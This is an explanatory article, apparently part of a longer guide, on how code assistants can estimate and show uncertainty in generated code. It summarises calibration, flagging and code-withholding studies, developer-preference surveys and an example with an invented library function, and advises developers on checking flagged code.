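Nine people can't repair every new program before a developer sees it. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, use stronger models to make the repairs, then test which scores predict where those repairs will be:

1. GPT-4o writes programs for 1,775 Python problems, and hidden tests show which programs fail.
2. Two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, repair the failing programs. The researchers keep the smallest repair that passes all the tests. If there is none, they use a known solution, and if they don't have one, they drop the program.
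3. Every token that the repair changes counts as wrong. So does a token with missing code just before it, which gives omissions a place in the program.
4. A scoring method estimates the chance that each line is right, and Platt scaling adjusts these estimates to match the results.

The table shows how well four scores worked for individual lines.

| Score | Skill before recalibration | Skill after | AUROC |
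|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Share of five more programs that keep the same tokens | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o's own rating of the line | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Hidden states of a small separate model | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.76 |

The separate model has only 0.5 billion parameters. It reads GPT-4o's finished program, so its score works even if the vendor hides GPT-4o's internals. But it needs many labelled programs, and it did much worse on problems left out of its training. On RepoCod, which contains functions from real GitHub projects, its skill was 0.08 even after recalibration on that dataset. GPT-4o's line ratings had a skill of 0.03 there, and comparing five more programs had a skill of 0.19.

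The separate model's skill drops partly because the first figure pools problem sets with very different pass rates. Pooling them inflates the skill, just as pooling languages does.

Comparing several programs looks like the best starting point for a rare language, because it needs labelled examples only to fit the two parameters of the Platt curve. It still fails if all the programs contain the same invented call. Labelled examples are also harder to get, because a person or model has to be able to repair the Gleam programs.

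### When to flag and when to withhold

Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023), in *R-U-SURE?*, treat flagging as a trade-off between the developer's time and the cost of errors. In the simplest version, a right token earns 1 point if the editor shows it normally, but only 0.7 if it flags the token, because the developer spends time checking it. A wrong token costs 1 point if shown normally and 0.3 if flagged, because the developer finds it sooner. Leaving the token out scores 0. If *q* is the chance that the token is right, the expected scores are

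- shown normally: *q* − (1 − *q*)
- flagged: 0.7*q* − 0.3(1 − *q*)
- left out: 0.

With these values, it is best to show the token normally if *q* is above 70%, flag it between 30% and 70%, and leave it out below 30%.

An unflagged error does more harm when the developer doesn't know the language, because they may miss it. If the penalty for one were 4 points instead of 1, flagging would be the best choice up to 92.5% confidence. These limits also rely on the model being well calibrated. If it gives an invented function a 95% chance of being right, the editor will show the function as ordinary code whichever limit it uses.

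The full method doesn't need a separate estimate of *q*. It generates several programs, treats each as one the user might want, and searches for the flags that score best on average. It can also end a suggestion before the uncertain part or keep only the most useful statements.

Some participants in the highlighting experiment preferred no suggestion to one full of highlights. Telling a model to abstain when unsure may not prevent such suggestions, since the small models that Rathnasuriya and Yang tested tended to answer anyway.

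### Leaving uncertain parts blank

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) introduces RisCoSet, which removes doubtful code and gives a statistical guarantee about the rest. This leaves a partial program for the developer to complete.

1. RisCoSet turns the program into a syntax tree, in which each statement, call and name is a node. It gives each node an uncertainty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it.
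2. It removes as few nodes as possible while keeping the total uncertainty of the others at or below a limit, λ. Removing a node also removes everything under it.
3. It does this for a set of calibration tasks with known correct programs. A task counts as a failure if no way of filling the gap produces one of those programs.
4. It chooses the largest λ for which a statistical test shows that the failure rate is no higher than a chosen level, such as 10%.

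The guarantee also has a confidence level, which was 90% in the experiments. With these settings, there is at least a 90% chance that calibration either returns a limit that fails on at most 10% of new tasks or returns nothing because it found no valid limit.

On three sets of Python problems, RisCoSet met its targets on average and removed up to 24.5% less code than the best earlier method. It can still leave large gaps. A version that skips some of the test runs during calibration removed 72% of the nodes on average to reach a target of 85.5% on MBPP. A nearly empty program is easy to complete correctly in principle, but it doesn't help the developer much.

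RisCoSet's guarantee assumes that the calibration tasks and the new tasks are independent random draws from the same source, so it doesn't apply to Gleam if all the calibration tasks are in Python. It also relies on the tests to identify correct programs. A model may give an invented Gleam function a high probability. The function then adds little uncertainty, and RisCoSet keeps it.

Adding a few Gleam tasks doesn't solve the problem, because the guarantee covers only the average over all tasks. Suppose 95% of tasks are in Python and 5% in Gleam. If the method fails on 5% of the Python tasks and 95% of the Gleam tasks, its overall failure rate is 9.5%, which is within the 10% limit.

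Calibrating on Gleam alone would make the guarantee apply to Gleam. But with the settings above, the statistical test requires at least 32 tasks to approve any limit, even if none of them fails, and more if one does, so RisCoSet would return nothing for a language with 30 calibration tasks.

### What developers prefer and what they do

Koohestani and colleagues found that recalibrated confidence barely predicted whether developers accepted code completions. They also studied how developers would like to see such a confidence score. Three designers sketched possible displays in 90-minute sessions, and five professional developers then discussed the options in interviews. The developers preferred warnings inside the editor that cover several lines, and wanted explanations rather than bare numbers. All five wanted to set the threshold themselves.

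The researchers then showed 153 professional developers pictures of two designs. One puts a yellow mark next to an automatic completion and shows a message suggesting a review when the developer hovers over it. The other highlights doubtful lines in yellow when the assistant generates a longer piece of code. The developers gave both designs a median rating of 3 out of 5 for usefulness, 3 for effect on trust and 2 for disruption. When asked to choose, 76 people (51.4%) preferred the highlighted lines, 55 (37.2%) preferred the mark on completions, and 17 (11.5%) wanted neither.

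A split of 76 to 55 could be due to chance (*p* is about 0.08). Both designs used colour without numbers, so the survey can't show whether developers prefer colour to numbers. The evidence that they do comes from the interviews and from the highlighting experiment, where participants almost unanimously disliked exact percentages. Most importantly, the survey measured preferences using still pictures, so it doesn't show whether either design would help developers reject wrong code.

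People can like an uncertainty display that doesn't improve their decisions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people without medical jobs answer difficult medical questions using AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty information, and others saw it for each word, each reasoning step or the whole answer.

People who saw the AI's uncertainty for each word agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty information (73% against 67%). People who saw it for each step opened the source links for fewer questions (32% against 56%) and searched the web less. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups (62% to 66%). A developer might likewise skip the documentation because a coloured display makes the code seem already checked.

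Warnings can also make people too cautious. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting uncertain parts of AI answers reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that the level of explanation affected developers' trust in the AI differently from their agreement with it. Microsoft's *Visual uncertainty highlighting*, a design guide entry based on the likely-edit highlights, recommends testing such displays with a system's actual users.

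### One doubtful call under each design

Suppose a developer asks for a Python program that reports the progress of a cloud deployment upgrade. The assistant writes `info = client.get_latest_upgrade_details(name)`, which calls the invented function described earlier. The real function in the Microsoft cloud library is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. In the table, the model is assumed to have given one part of the invented name a low probability.

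| Design | What the developer might see |
|---|---|
| Number for the whole answer | "72%" above the program, with no sign of which line is doubtful |
| Unlikely tokens | Colour on "latest", and also on the harmless variable name "info" |
| Doubtful line | The whole line in yellow, with a note that the function name is uncertain |
| Alternatives | Three other function names, some of which may also be invented |
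| Documentation link | The page for the closest real function in the installed library |
| Blank | "info = client.____", with the rest of the program unchanged |
| No answer | A message that the assistant found no matching function, with search terms for the documentation |

If the model had given the invented name a probability of 95%, the colours and the blank would probably disappear, and the number might rise. An index lookup like the one Jain's group used would still catch the error, and the editor could show a message such as "this function isn't in your installed version".

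The developer should check which version of the library is installed and look up the function in that version's documentation. If a link or list points to a different function, they should also read what it does, because the library has similar functions for other kinds of upgrade. They should then compare the function's parameters with the call and run the program on a test deployment whose progress they already know.

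Developers should also check the lines that use the result of a flagged function call, even if the editor hasn't flagged those lines. For example, the assistant might have written "info.percent_complete" on the next line, when the real function returns that information under a different name. The program could then still fail after the developer corrects the function name.
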